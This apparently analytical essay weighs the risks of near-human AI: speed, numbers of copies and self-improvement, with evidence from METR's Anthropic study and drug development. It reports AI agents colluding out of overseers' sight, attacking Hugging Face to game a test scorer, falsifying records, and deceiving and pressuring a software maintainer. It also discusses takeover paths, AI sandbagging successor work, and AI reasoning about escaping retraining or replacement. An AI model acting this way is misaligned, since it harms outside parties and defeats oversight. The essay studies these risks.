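AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed* compares controlling AI to braking a car to explain why an off switch might not be enough. At 108 km/h, a car covers 45 metres during a driver's reaction time of one and a half seconds, so even perfect brakes can't save a driver who notices a wall 40 metres ahead. People keep technology safe by noticing problems, working out what is happening and choosing a response, all of which takes time. If events moved fast enough, people would have no meaningful part in them, and a future that people don't choose is likely to be bad for them.

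Today's systems already work at about ten times human speed, according to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. A machine running at that speed for all 168 hours of the week would do 1,680 hours of human work, which would take someone with a 40-hour week 42 weeks. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) puts the advantage at "roughly 50x", in a passage that the newsletter Noahpinion quotes. That figure would fit a researcher who actually works about 34 hours a week.

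Much of this lead would build up while nobody was watching. Between 6 p.m. on Friday and 9 a.m. on Monday, the machine would do almost 16 working weeks of thinking. If a security team took one day to answer each of its moves, the machine could do six working weeks of thinking before the next one.

AI Impacts also applies the argument to the pace of new AI systems, of other inventions such as weapons, and of social change. It quotes the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who worries that if AI abilities rise quickly, people will have little time to learn from early warnings before much more capable systems arrive. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists other dangers that rapid progress could bring, including new bioweapons, drone swarms and a takeover by whoever controls the AI. If thirty years' worth of inventions arrived in three years, a parliament that needs that long to pass a law would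 struggle to keep up.

But people can control processes much faster than themselves if they set the rules in advance. Stock exchanges halt trading automatically when prices fall sharply, because no human could react in time. AI Impacts lists a similar counterargument, that AI will probably speed up the detection of dangers as well as the dangers themselves. It also questions whether deliberate steering has had much to do with civilisation's survival so far. These are fair points, but automatic rules catch only the kinds of trouble somebody foresaw. A defending AI that could handle surprises would need its own judgement, and people would have to trust its aims.

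### The argument from numbers

Training a powerful AI system takes far more computing than running another copy of it. *How Deadly Will Roughly-Human-Level AGI Be?*, an online discussion of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do any intellectual task a person can), uses this difference to argue that a system that escaped from its owners could kill everyone without becoming more intelligent. On this view, the system might be able to copy itself long before it could train a more intelligent successor. The copies would share the same values, which might make them extraordinarily good at working together, and they could run many research projects at once.

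One reply in the same discussion is that a mind running very fast in many perfectly coordinated copies is no longer human-level and is more like a rival civilisation, and that the first human-level AI might think fifty times more slowly than a person. Patel's figure for current systems makes such slowness look unlikely, but the rest of the reply is useful because it separates the danger of a near-human mind from assumptions about how many copies would run and how well they would cooperate.

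Ten thousand copies, each doing 42 human weeks of work in a calendar week, would together do about 8,000 years of work in that week if the work divided perfectly, but it rarely does. Economists describe the loss with a "stepping on toes" parameter, λ, so that N workers achieve N^λ times as much as one. If λ is 1, nothing is lost, and if it is 0.5, a hundred workers achieve only ten times as much as one. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”* reports that Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, estimates λ at 0.5 to 0.7 for groups of agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, much the same as for human teams. Ten thousand copies would then achieve between 100 and about 630 times as much as one copy, so in a week they would still do what would take one person roughly 80 to 500 years.

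Human teams suffer the same loss as they grow, so speed is worth more than numbers. At Ord's values, a human team would have to be about 200 to 1,800 times as large to keep up with equally able machines working 42 times as fast. At that speed, a hundred machine workers could match at least 20,000 people if the job consisted entirely of thinking.

Experiments suggest that extra copies help even less with hard problems. Understanding AI reports that when Anthropic tested groups of Claude Opus 5.5 agents, going from one agent to ten brought the biggest improvement. A hundred agents did far better than ten or thirty within two hours, but the smaller groups caught up given more time. In September, OpenAI announced that about 10,000 agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in mathematics, in a few days. Noam Brown, who works on groups of agents at OpenAI, said he would give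 the use of many agents less than 10% of the credit, and that 1,000 might have done nearly as well.

In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam concludes from such results that adding agents mostly increases speed. He thinks the ability to solve harder problems grows at best logarithmically, with each tenfold increase in agents adding the same amount. If so, going from ten agents to 10,000 would add only three times as much as going from one to ten. In a September paper from Microsoft Research and Berkeley, however, teams of agents outscored single agents that had plenty of time and resources, and the single agent failed completely on one task.

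Larger groups also don't always cooperate better. destinationCRM's *How Many AI Agents Are Too Many?* describes research by NTT Research and Harvard in which groups above a certain size split into camps that interpreted the same evidence differently. Copies could therefore disagree even if they do have the same values.

This evidence weakens the idea that a crowd of near-human minds would amount to a vastly more intelligent one. It is less reassuring about attacks, because an attacker often needs to find only one weakness, and that search is unusually easy to divide. Thousands of copies can look in different places, and when one succeeds it can tell the rest.

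### What a fast mind would have to wait for

A machine that thinks 42 times as fast as a person still has to wait for deliveries, chemical reactions and other people. Suppose a project takes people a year, and they spend a share w of that year on things the machine cannot speed up. The machine then needs w + (1 − w)/42 years to do the same project.

| Share of the project that can't go faster | Time the machine needs | Gain in speed |
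|---|---|---|
| None | 9 days | 42 times |
| 1% | 12 days | 30 times |
| 10% | 44 days | 8 times |
| 50% | 187 days | 2 times |
| 90% | 329 days | 1.1 times |

AI research itself seems to involve a lot of waiting. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* argues that AI companies have enough researchers but too little computing power for experiments. Naam notes that OpenAI used 124 times as many tokens (the text fragments a model reads and writes) per researcher, but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments.

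In *When Machines Improve Machines*, Vinding extends the point to the whole economy. If everybody woke up tomorrow with an IQ of 200, cars would be no faster and power stations would produce no more energy. Many machines already reach 15 to 40% of the efficiency that physics allows, so their efficiency couldn't double more than a couple of times. He expects that even if a million times as many agents were writing software, hardware production and energy would become the bottlenecks. A machine trying to defeat humanity by force would need factories, which humans run.

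This is a strong argument against a sudden conquest by a slightly superhuman machine. It is weaker against damage done through computers, which can involve almost no waiting. A machine could also get people to do the physical work for it by paying or deceiving them. If it was useful, people would build the factories and power stations without being deceived.

Noahpinion's *Superintelligence is already here, today* lists what present AI would need before it could take control of Earth: permanent autonomy and long-term memory, highly capable robots, and full automation of the AI production chain. The list does not include greater intelligence. If the list is right, keeping a machine near human level would protect people less than keeping it dependent on them.

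### Organisations and rival machines

Vinding quotes Naam's 2010 argument that companies such as Intel are already superhuman intelligences, made of people, software and stored knowledge. Intel designs chips that no single engineer could design, and uses computers built with those chips to design better ones. It hasn't taken over the world, and it also depends on a much larger economy. Naam observes that companies tend to grow more slowly as they get bigger.

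The comparison with companies shows that greater ability need not bring total control, but it omits the reasons companies are relatively safe. Their employees need a habitable planet, stop work at night, and sometimes refuse orders or talk to journalists. A company of 10,000 copies would have no such employees. It would also do purely mental work 42 times as fast as Intel.

Rival machines might provide some of the checks that employees and competitors provide now. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026) treats intelligence as a product of groups and institutions, and points out that researchers have hardly applied a century of work on human organisations to AI. Bownds (2026) summarises its proposal as a system of roles, audits and countervailing powers, like a courtroom, where justice does not depend on every lawyer being good. Thompson's model relies on similar competition,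 with equally strong rivals limiting what each can take.

However, an auditor trained in the same way as the system it checks may share that system's faults, and may find it easier to cooperate with the system than to report it. Patel told the economist Tyler Cowen that AI systems might soon outnumber and outthink humanity while remaining as willing as they are now to falsify evidence. Hot Air's *How Soon Will AI Dramatically Change the Economy?* (2026) quotes Patel as saying that he doesn't know whether this would lead to a takeover, but "I think it's very plausible that it does". Two incidents in July 2026 give some evidence about how such systems behave towards one another.

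### The attack on Hugging Face

On 8 July, OpenAI began a cybersecurity test with tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), conducted with Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 of the agents had set up a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

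Many of these agents had been given impossible tasks by mistake. They still aimed for a passing score, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, adds that they rarely seemed to be trying to deceive humans.

The agents cooperated much as the argument from numbers predicts. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group, and one coordinator handed out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Of the 533 agents that had been in contact with the group for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% quickly joined it, although they recognised that the attack was outside their task. In a human conspiracy of that size, more people would surely have refused. Different models also took part together instead of checking each other as rivals. Greenblatt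 attributes roughly 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol and most of the rest to an unreleased internal model from the same company.

This cooperation comes at least partly from training. Understanding AI reports that OpenAI now trains some models alongside other agents and encourages them to reach goals together, which Brown called very difficult to do. One Useful Thing's *The Dot and the Swarm* admits it was wrong to expect that people would have to design organisations for agents, much as they build companies. Developers could presumably train for less cooperation, but they would give up some useful work.

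The group also made a large mistake. Within four hours it could produce the right answer to any task in the test, but the agents believed that the scorer would check how they had got their answers, so they spent days looking for ways around that check. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had never installed such a check. Hundreds of agents attacked a company because of this shared belief, when they could have submitted their answers and passed. The agents also sometimes clashed with each other, and by 13 July they still had not found the general method they wanted for fooling the scorer.

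A machine does not have to be better than people at most things to organise a serious attack. These systems had poor judgement, and their generation still failed at most ordinary freelance jobs. Yet over several days they completed a joint project that METR thinks even a long-running agent of similar ability could not have completed alone.

The incident also supports the argument from speed. The agents were active for a week, and METR's report appeared six weeks later. Three investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises. They could not read all of the more than one thousand extremely long transcripts, so they relied heavily on AI agents that METR describes as often unreliable. They used GPT-5.6 Sol to look for agents that had falsified their records, and it missed some cases. People also misunderstood the agents' motive at first. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges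 independent root cause investigations* repeats OpenAI's early account that the agents wanted to steal solutions.

### The British tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported the second incident. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of one cybersecurity challenge, with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions in total against real people or organisations on the internet. Nine of the ten were among the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5, and the other was among the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. A single agent took most of the actions in one sustained effort.

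In the worst case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on somebody being careful. Agents cooperated here as well. One left public messages offering to work with others on the challenge, and later agents used material it left behind.

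Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone. AISI concludes that they did so to complete their task. The security researcher Bruce Schneier (2026) calls this "genie behavior" in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*. AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agents to believe that no permitted solution existed, but in others they broke the limits even when they had the instructions they needed. AISI does not know to what extent the agents believed the situation was a fictional test, or how often they would act this way elsewhere.

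The behaviour began on Saturday 25 July, but AISI's security team did not notice it until the morning of Tuesday 28 July. All the runs had stopped within an hour of the alert, so almost all of the delay was in detection. Better monitoring, which AISI is now introducing, could make that delay much shorter.

### From an incident to lasting control

Neither incident came close to ending human control for good. The agents ran on computers that other people owned, and they were pursuing scores in a test. Activity against Hugging Face fell sharply on 12 July after the runs of many agents ended, including all the central coordinators METR had identified, and the company cut off access the next day. That is reassuring, but METR's investigation stopped at 13 July, and OpenAI has said that agents went on to compromise more of its own systems after that. METR also did not examine whether the agents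 would have done worse things in other circumstances.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, gives her own opinion in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. To her, the attack feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" compared with the cheating that researchers knew of six months earlier. She expects that within another six months, agents will probably be able to keep a hidden group of themselves running inside an AI company. The group could then interfere with the systems meant to detect it and draw in newer models as the company built them. As the company handed over more work, the group could come to control the development of later AI systems, which governments and armies might by then depend on.

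A commenter on Cotra's essay lists ways AI could take over, such as robots, nuclear weapons and advanced nanotechnology, and doubts that most will be available within six months. The takeover Cotra describes would need none of these at the start, because people would keep supplying the computers and doing the physical work. But those people would have to overlook the group of agents for a long time while giving it more responsibility. The July agents did little to hide from human investigators, and Cotra thinks they could easily have done more if they had been trying to fool people instead of a scorer. That is plausible, but avoiding detection for months is much harder than cooperating for a week, and no published case shows agents doing it.

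The estimate of "more than 50%" is therefore hard to accept as a measure of distance. The incidents do establish that near-human systems can act together against their developers' wishes, and that people can be slow to notice. Whether this becomes a catastrophe depends on how much people let the systems run unchecked, and a more capable machine would give them more reason to leave it unchecked. AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) argues for expecting gradual change that people can adapt to, but makes an exception for a break such as recursive self-improvement.

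Running more agents also creates more chances for something to go wrong. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies. If there were 50 serious incidents and people had a 99% chance of stopping each one, the chance that at least one got through would be about 40%. With a 99.9% chance of stopping each one, it would fall to about 5%, but ten times as many incidents would bring it back to about 40%. Most failures that got through would fall far short of a catastrophe. Still, a company that runs ten times as many agents needs safeguards that fail about a tenth as often to keep its total risk the same.

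## Whether it would stay close to human level

A machine that was slightly ahead of the best scientists in January could be far ahead of them by December if it kept improving itself. People who had accepted the risk of a near-human machine would then face the risk of a much stronger one. Chalmers thinks AI a little above human level would lead to AI far above it, though over years or decades. Whether he is right depends largely on how AI research changes once AI does more of it.

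### The feedback loop

Better AI software can do more AI research, and more research makes the software better. But each new idea also tends to be harder to find than the last. A standard growth model from economics combines the two effects:

growth rate of S = k × E^λ × S^(−β).

S is the quality of the software, roughly the amount of useful work it gets out of a given computer. E is research effort, and k is a constant. The exponent λ is the "stepping on toes" parameter again, and a value below 1 means some of the extra effort is lost. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, the same effort produces about 30% less progress after each doubling of S.

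While people do the research, E depends on how many researchers a company can hire. Now suppose that AI does all of it on a fixed number of computers. Software that is twice as good then supplies twice the effort, so E rises in step with S and the equation becomes

growth rate of S = k × S^(λ − β).

If λ is greater than β, each improvement brings the next one sooner, causing an intelligence explosion. If λ is smaller than β, progress slows down. In July 2026, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham introduced a new model of this question in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, written for METR.

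Suppose the first doubling of S takes six months. If λ − β is 0.2, each doubling multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.2, an increase of about 15%. The first three doublings then take 6, 5.2 and 4.5 months, and any number of doublings takes less than about 46 months in total. If λ − β is −0.2, the first three take 6, 6.9 and 7.9 months. The table also gives the time needed for ten doublings, which make the software about 1,000 times as good.

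| λ − β | First three doublings, in months | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 6, 5.2, 4.5 | 2.9 years |
| 0 | 6, 6, 6 | 5 years |
| −0.2 | 6, 6.9, 7.9 | 10 years |
| −1 | 6, 12, 24 | 511 years |

Rejecting the intelligence explosion therefore does not show that the machine would stay near human level. At −0.2, progress slows with every step, but the software still becomes 1,000 times as good within about ten years. Progress nearly stops only at around −1.

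The dates are also very sensitive to the exponents. If λ − β were 0.1, the series would end after about 90 months, and if it were 0.3, after 32. Nobody can measure λ and β accurately enough to tell these cases apart. Ord's estimates for groups of agents put λ between 0.5 and 0.7, in which case an explosion would require an even lower β. But better software might think faster instead of running as more copies, which would waste less effort, so the true λ could be closer to 1.

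A shortage of computing power for experiments would have the opposite effect. If experiments were all that mattered, OpenAI's 124-fold increase in tokens and 1.6-fold increase in experiments would imply a λ of only about 0.1. This estimate is probably too low, since some of the extra tokens must have gone into choosing better experiments.

It is also unclear how much intelligence each doubling of S would add. If every doubling added the same small increment, software 1,000 times as good would be only about ten of those increments ahead. This is perhaps the best reason to think that the machine might stay close to human level for some time despite fast progress in software.

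### Faster progress without an explosion

Companies keep buying more computers, so the number is not really fixed. This allows for a case between explosion and slowdown, in which AI greatly speeds up progress but the pace then levels off.

Progress is steady when the gain from extra effort exactly makes up for ideas getting harder to find, so that λ times the growth rate of effort, E, equals β times the growth rate of software, S. Suppose λ is 0.6, β is 0.8, and effort from outside the loop grows by 10% a year. Without AI researchers, software improves by 7.5% a year, since 0.6 × 10 = 0.8 × 7.5. With AI doing the research, effort grows by 10% plus the growth rate of software. Software then improves at a steady 30% a year, four times as fast as without AI researchers, because 0.6 × (10 + 30) = 0.8 × 30.

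In general, this feedback speeds up progress by a factor of

1 / (1 − λ/β).

If λ/β is 0.5, the pace doubles. As λ/β approaches 1, the multiplier grows without limit, and at 1 or above, progress explodes instead of settling at a steady pace. So a company whose progress has doubled could be settling at a faster steady pace or be in the early stages of an explosion, and the two would look much the same at first.

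### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed evidence of such a speed-up comes from METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face attack. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, a small METR team studied how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. It published its conclusions on 5 November, and Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement) quotes them at length. The team saw test scores for unreleased models, along with data on computing power, staffing, code and spending on agents, and interviewed about 15 employees. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that the team did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or to the unreleased models themselves.

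Anthropic combines its models' test results into a single index, adapted from one by the research group Epoch AI. METR found that since October 2025 this index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic now improves its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

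The unreleased models affect this result. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's figure is higher than the 1.7-times speed-up given in Anthropic's technical document for its Haiku 5.5 model because METR includes newer models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three of these newer models finished training between July and October. Mowshowitz says that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that the pace had not changed apart from a single jump with Claude Mythos.

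METR is confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not cause the acceleration. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started it but cannot explain why it has lasted. METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the present acceleration.

The 80% is AI's share of the acceleration, not of all the research. If Anthropic's old pace is 1 and its new pace is 1.9, the acceleration is 0.9, and 80% of that is 0.72. Without AI, Anthropic would still be progressing at about 1.2 times its old pace. On these figures, AI has made progress about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise be and accounts for a little under two-fifths of total progress.

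People still direct the work, so this is Ball's weak recursion. Employees told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting them, although the team saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports METR's view that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of training.

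METR also looked for obstacles that might halt progress in the next 12 months, such as a shortage of data, computing power or new algorithms, and found no evidence of a significant one. But it is not confident in this finding, because its view of these obstacles changed several times as more information came in.

### How reliable the doubling is

According to Lorica, other ways of analysing the same test results give estimates of the acceleration between 1.1 and 2.9 times, and adding models from other companies reduces the estimate to 1.4. If the acceleration were only 1.4 times and AI caused 80% of it, AI would have sped up progress by about 30% instead of 60%. At 1.1 times, there would be very little acceleration for AI to have caused.

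The index also consists largely of tasks that are easy to check, and AI may be improving more slowly at work with no clear right answer. METR also cautions, according to Infobae, that Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the company's normal pace was 25% higher than the one METR used for comparison, the speed-up would be 1.5 times instead of 1.9. But METR may also have underestimated progress. Its summary, reproduced in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, mentions evidence that some growth rates have recently risen further and that the index has sometimes understated practical gains.

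AI progress can also accelerate without a feedback loop. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of ability and tested how well each curve predicted other data. Three measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, caused by reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. Those models first appeared in 2024, so they don't easily explain a change of pace in October 2025. But a new training method could have the same effect, and METR accepts that causes other than AI probably played a large part in that change.

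Anthropic's staff report much larger gains. In informal polls in October, users of the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the figure they had given for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence, since people put little effort into them and one person's gain is not the same as the company's. The larger and smaller figures can both be right, because if AI speeds up about half of the work twelvefold and the other half not at all, the whole job goes only about 1.8 times as fast.

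Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. From that increase, METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) estimates that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's effective output in every model he tried. He assumes that a line of code is as good and as concise as it used to be, which is doubtful when a machine can produce code so easily. Some of his colleagues disagree with him, and although Claude checked the mathematics, no second person did.

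Outsiders cannot check much of METR's case either. The team gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defends this on the grounds that the details are commercially sensitive and would help other developers go faster. That may well be true, but without the evidence the public has to rely on METR's judgement.

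There are some reasons to trust METR's assessment. METR takes no payment from the companies, though they give it free use of their models. Mowshowitz says that its team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for this year. McCandlish agrees with many of the conclusions, but his agreement is weaker evidence because Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public and investors like fast progress. On balance, AI is probably speeding up Anthropic's research considerably, but a single before-and-after comparison cannot show whether each improvement will speed up the next one.

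### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic has a rule for this situation, which Rodriguez describes as the point where AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything in its own AI development. In its August risk report, the company said it did not believe its models had reached this point.

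METR reviewed both the public report and a private version. It concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Cotra, who works at METR, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Anthropic's published estimates have been moving towards it. Mowshowitz notes that the estimated speed-up in the document for Claude Opus 5.5 was at least 1.5 times, and the estimate for Haiku 5.5, only weeks later, was 1.7 times.

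Whether Cotra is right may depend on whether the rule counts all causes of the faster pace or only AI. All causes together have nearly doubled the pace, but by METR's central figures, AI alone has raised it by a factor of 1.6. McCandlish has promised a report on where the company stands.

METR (2026) had already disputed Anthropic's evidence in May, when it found that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR criticised for its sample size, framing and coarse questions. METR also thought the argument overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it. In the autumn, METR found roughly this kind of speed-up.

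### The case that the loop is weak

In September, before METR published its results, the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam estimated that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he still expects very rapid progress by the standards of almost any other technology, and says he could be wrong because forecasters have often underestimated AI.

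The growth model gives a way to compare his estimate with METR's. A loop that just sustains itself has a λ/β of 1, so Naam's estimate corresponds to a value between 0.1 and 0.2, which would speed up progress by 11 to 25%. METR's central figures imply that AI has sped up Anthropic's progress by about 60%, which corresponds to a value of about 0.4. The comparison is crude because the formula applies only once the pace of progress has settled, and Anthropic's has not. If it is roughly right, the loop is stronger than Naam thought but less than half as strong as an explosion requires. AI was only assisting with the research at the time, so the loop should get stronger as people hand over more of the work.

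Naam returned to the subject in November in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data from inside OpenAI and Google. He argues that AI handles much shorter tasks in real research than forecasters infer from benchmarks, because benchmarks tend to use neat tasks that a computer can mark. In his data, the length of task that OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than forecasters predicted.

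OpenAI's estimates support him. Its agents have doubled their success rate on two-to-four-hour research tasks since March, but they still fail more than half, so they can be 80% reliable only on shorter tasks. AI can therefore improve quickly and still be far from running a research project by itself.

Naam's findings and METR's are about different companies, because Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, which has not published data of the same quality. Naam looks at how long a task agents can finish on their own, while METR measures how fast a company improves its models with people in charge. An assistant that can be trusted with only an hour's work at a time could still double a laboratory's pace. But agents would have to manage much longer tasks for the loop to run without people, and Naam's evidence is more relevant than METR's to whether they can.

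Some people expect that to happen soon. Mowshowitz cites Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's internal figures and concluded that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance that AI fully automates AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and would be surprised if nothing close to it happens by the end of 2028, if nobody slows down. He reports that Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months. Mowshowitz also warns that some people are overreacting to METR and treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected case. Extrapolating from about a year of faster progress is risky, as the dates in the growth model show.

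### A reason for the machine to hold back

The growth model assumes that AI systems will do whatever research improves them. The law professor Peter Salib disputes this. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that a capable system would have the same reason to avoid building a stronger one as people have. (He writes of AI systems' fears and wants, but says that readers can take these as metaphors for how the systems would act.)

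His example is a system that aims to make paperclips. It builds a more capable system to collect steel, and the new system starts taking apart the computers that the old one runs on. The old system tries to switch it off, but the new one couldn't collect steel if it were off, so it destroys the old one first.

Giving the successor the same aim might not help. If each system aims to make as many paperclips as possible itself, the two become rivals for steel. The old system could avoid this by tying both to one shared score, so that neither could gain at the other's expense. Salib replies, much as Yudkowsky and Soares do, that training often leaves a system pursuing something other than its score. The old system might by now aim for steel itself, because collecting steel used to bring high scores. A successor that found a way to make paperclips cheaply from aluminium would then be useless to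 it. To pass on its actual aim, the old system would have to find it among its own billions of numbers, which human researchers cannot do either.

Salib thinks that whether AI would stay near human level depends largely on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, recognising the danger of doing so, and aligning the improved version. A system that could improve itself before it recognised the danger might go ahead, while one that recognised the danger but could not yet align a successor would wait. He thinks the second case is more likely, because roughly human-level intelligence is enough to see the problem but has not been enough to solve it. He therefore predicts progress will level off for a time near human level, "at least if AIs have their way". Competition might still push each system to improve itself for fear of the others, but Salib cites work in game theory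 suggesting that AI systems could cooperate more easily than people to prevent this.

Salib found only one earlier academic paper on the question, by the economist Joshua Gans. Gans assumes that a system can improve itself only by building narrower systems that specialise in gaining power, and that it cannot solve alignment. Salib's argument does not depend on either assumption.

Salib's case is strongest for deeper changes, such as retraining, but many improvements hardly threaten a system's aims. A system could move to faster chips, use better search tools, or run temporary copies and delete them once they had finished a task. A large gain in speed might still alter its behaviour, but a machine that was already slightly superhuman could gain a great deal from speed and copies alone.

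A system might also decide the risk was worth taking. Suppose an improved version would achieve ten times as much of the system's aim if it kept that aim, and nothing if it did not. By the reasoning in Bostrom's simplest model, the system should go ahead if the chance of losing the aim is below 90%. If the system also had a 50% chance of being retrained or replaced if it stayed as it was, the limit would rise to 95%. A system with a modest aim that it could already achieve would have much less reason to gamble. Salib is right that the system faces a danger, but danger alone does not make it hold back, and it has not made people hold back either.

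At present, people decide whether AI systems work on their successors. Claude helps to build its successors because Anthropic's researchers tell it to. For Salib's plateau to occur, AI systems would have to refuse the work or secretly do it badly, and keep doing so while their makers tried to train them to stop. Progress would then stop near human level, but only because the companies had lost control of their systems. Even then, the pause would last only until a system learned to align its successors with its own aims, and those aims might not be good for people.

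Nobody can test the prediction yet, because no system is at human level across most work. The acceleration at Anthropic is not evidence for it. Salib does not treat his argument as a reason to relax, because even a system that never improved itself could hack, deceive people or control weapons.

### How long it might last

Nothing in the growth model makes human level a natural stopping point. Its exponents describe how research responds to effort, and there is no obvious reason for the returns to research to collapse just when software becomes slightly better than the best scientists.

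A partial stall is easier to imagine. AI systems can learn from their own attempts in fields like mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. For skills a computer can't check, such as research judgement, people have to provide examples and grade the answers, so progress might slow as the systems overtook the people grading them. The result could be a machine that was slightly superhuman on average but far beyond human comprehension in some fields.

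Suppose that three doublings of software quality separate a machine slightly ahead of people from one that nobody can follow. At the rates in the table, the machine would cover that distance in 16 months if λ − β was 0.2, in 21 months if it was −0.2, and in three and a half years if it was −1. If the distance was ten doublings, it would take between three and ten years in all but the last case. Both the distances and the speeds are guesses, but they suggest a period of years. If nobody stopped it, the machine would stay near human level for 30 years only if returns diminished steeply or the distance was very long, and computing power grew too slowly to make up for either. The chance of that seems to be about one in ten, although nobody can calculate it.

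Deliberate limits could make the machine much more likely to stay near human level for a long time, if people managed to enforce them. Suppose the probability of catastrophe is 5% if it stays near that level and 30% if it keeps improving. If it has a 10% chance of staying there, the total risk of launching it is 27.5%. If its makers could raise that chance to 90%, the risk would fall to 7.5%.

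## How much of the benefit needs such a machine

If a slightly superhuman machine cured a disease in 2035 that people with weaker AI would have cured in 2040, it would have made treatment available five years earlier. Only that difference could justify the extra risk of building it. Much of the case for the machine therefore depends on how far medicine would advance without it.

### Amodei's compressed century

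Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* describes an AI system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. It works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person, runs as millions of copies and can direct laboratory equipment through a computer. Amodei predicts that such a system could achieve in 5 to 10 years what biologists alone would achieve in 50 to 100. His argument doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion, so it also applies to a machine that stays near human level.

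Amodei doesn't expect instant results, because extra intelligence helps only when a project is short of it. An air force with no spare planes gains little from more pilots. He lists five other things that can hold a project back. Cells and animals grow at their own pace. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, where researchers have many theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them. Some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict far ahead. People set limits through laws, habits and the rules for clinical trials, and there are also limits set by the laws of physics. He thinks intelligence can eventually get round some of these limits, for instance by developing laboratory tests that replace experiments on live animals.

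Amodei's optimism comes from his view of how biology advances. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, such as gene editing or a better kind of microscope, drives more than half of all progress in the field. The same researchers often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Some discoveries also came late, such as the use of CRISPR, a defence system in bacteria, to edit genes. Biologists had known about CRISPR since the 1980s but took another 25 years to see this use. Amodei guesses that hundreds of such discoveries remain to be made and that many copies of a clever system could pursue them at the same time. He doubts that they could make a century of progress in one year, because some experiments depend on the results of others.

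CRISPR is good evidence that biologists miss things, but Amodei picked it with hindsight, and he doesn't count the ideas that looked just as promising and then failed in the laboratory. Ord's estimates of how much agents get in each other's way imply that the tenfold speed-up in discoveries would take 27 to 100 times the research effort. Millions of copies could easily do that much thinking, but somebody would have to build many more laboratories for them.

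### One drug, from idea to patient

A new drug typically takes 10 to 15 years to develop (Buntz, 2025, *Anthropic unveils Claude for Life Sciences with human-level performance at some tasks*). The table divides the midpoint, 12.5 years, into stages. *AI in drug discovery* (Singh, 2026) puts the time from choosing a biological target to having a candidate drug at three to four years by traditional methods. That step took 18 months with AI for rentosertib, a treatment for scarring of the lungs.

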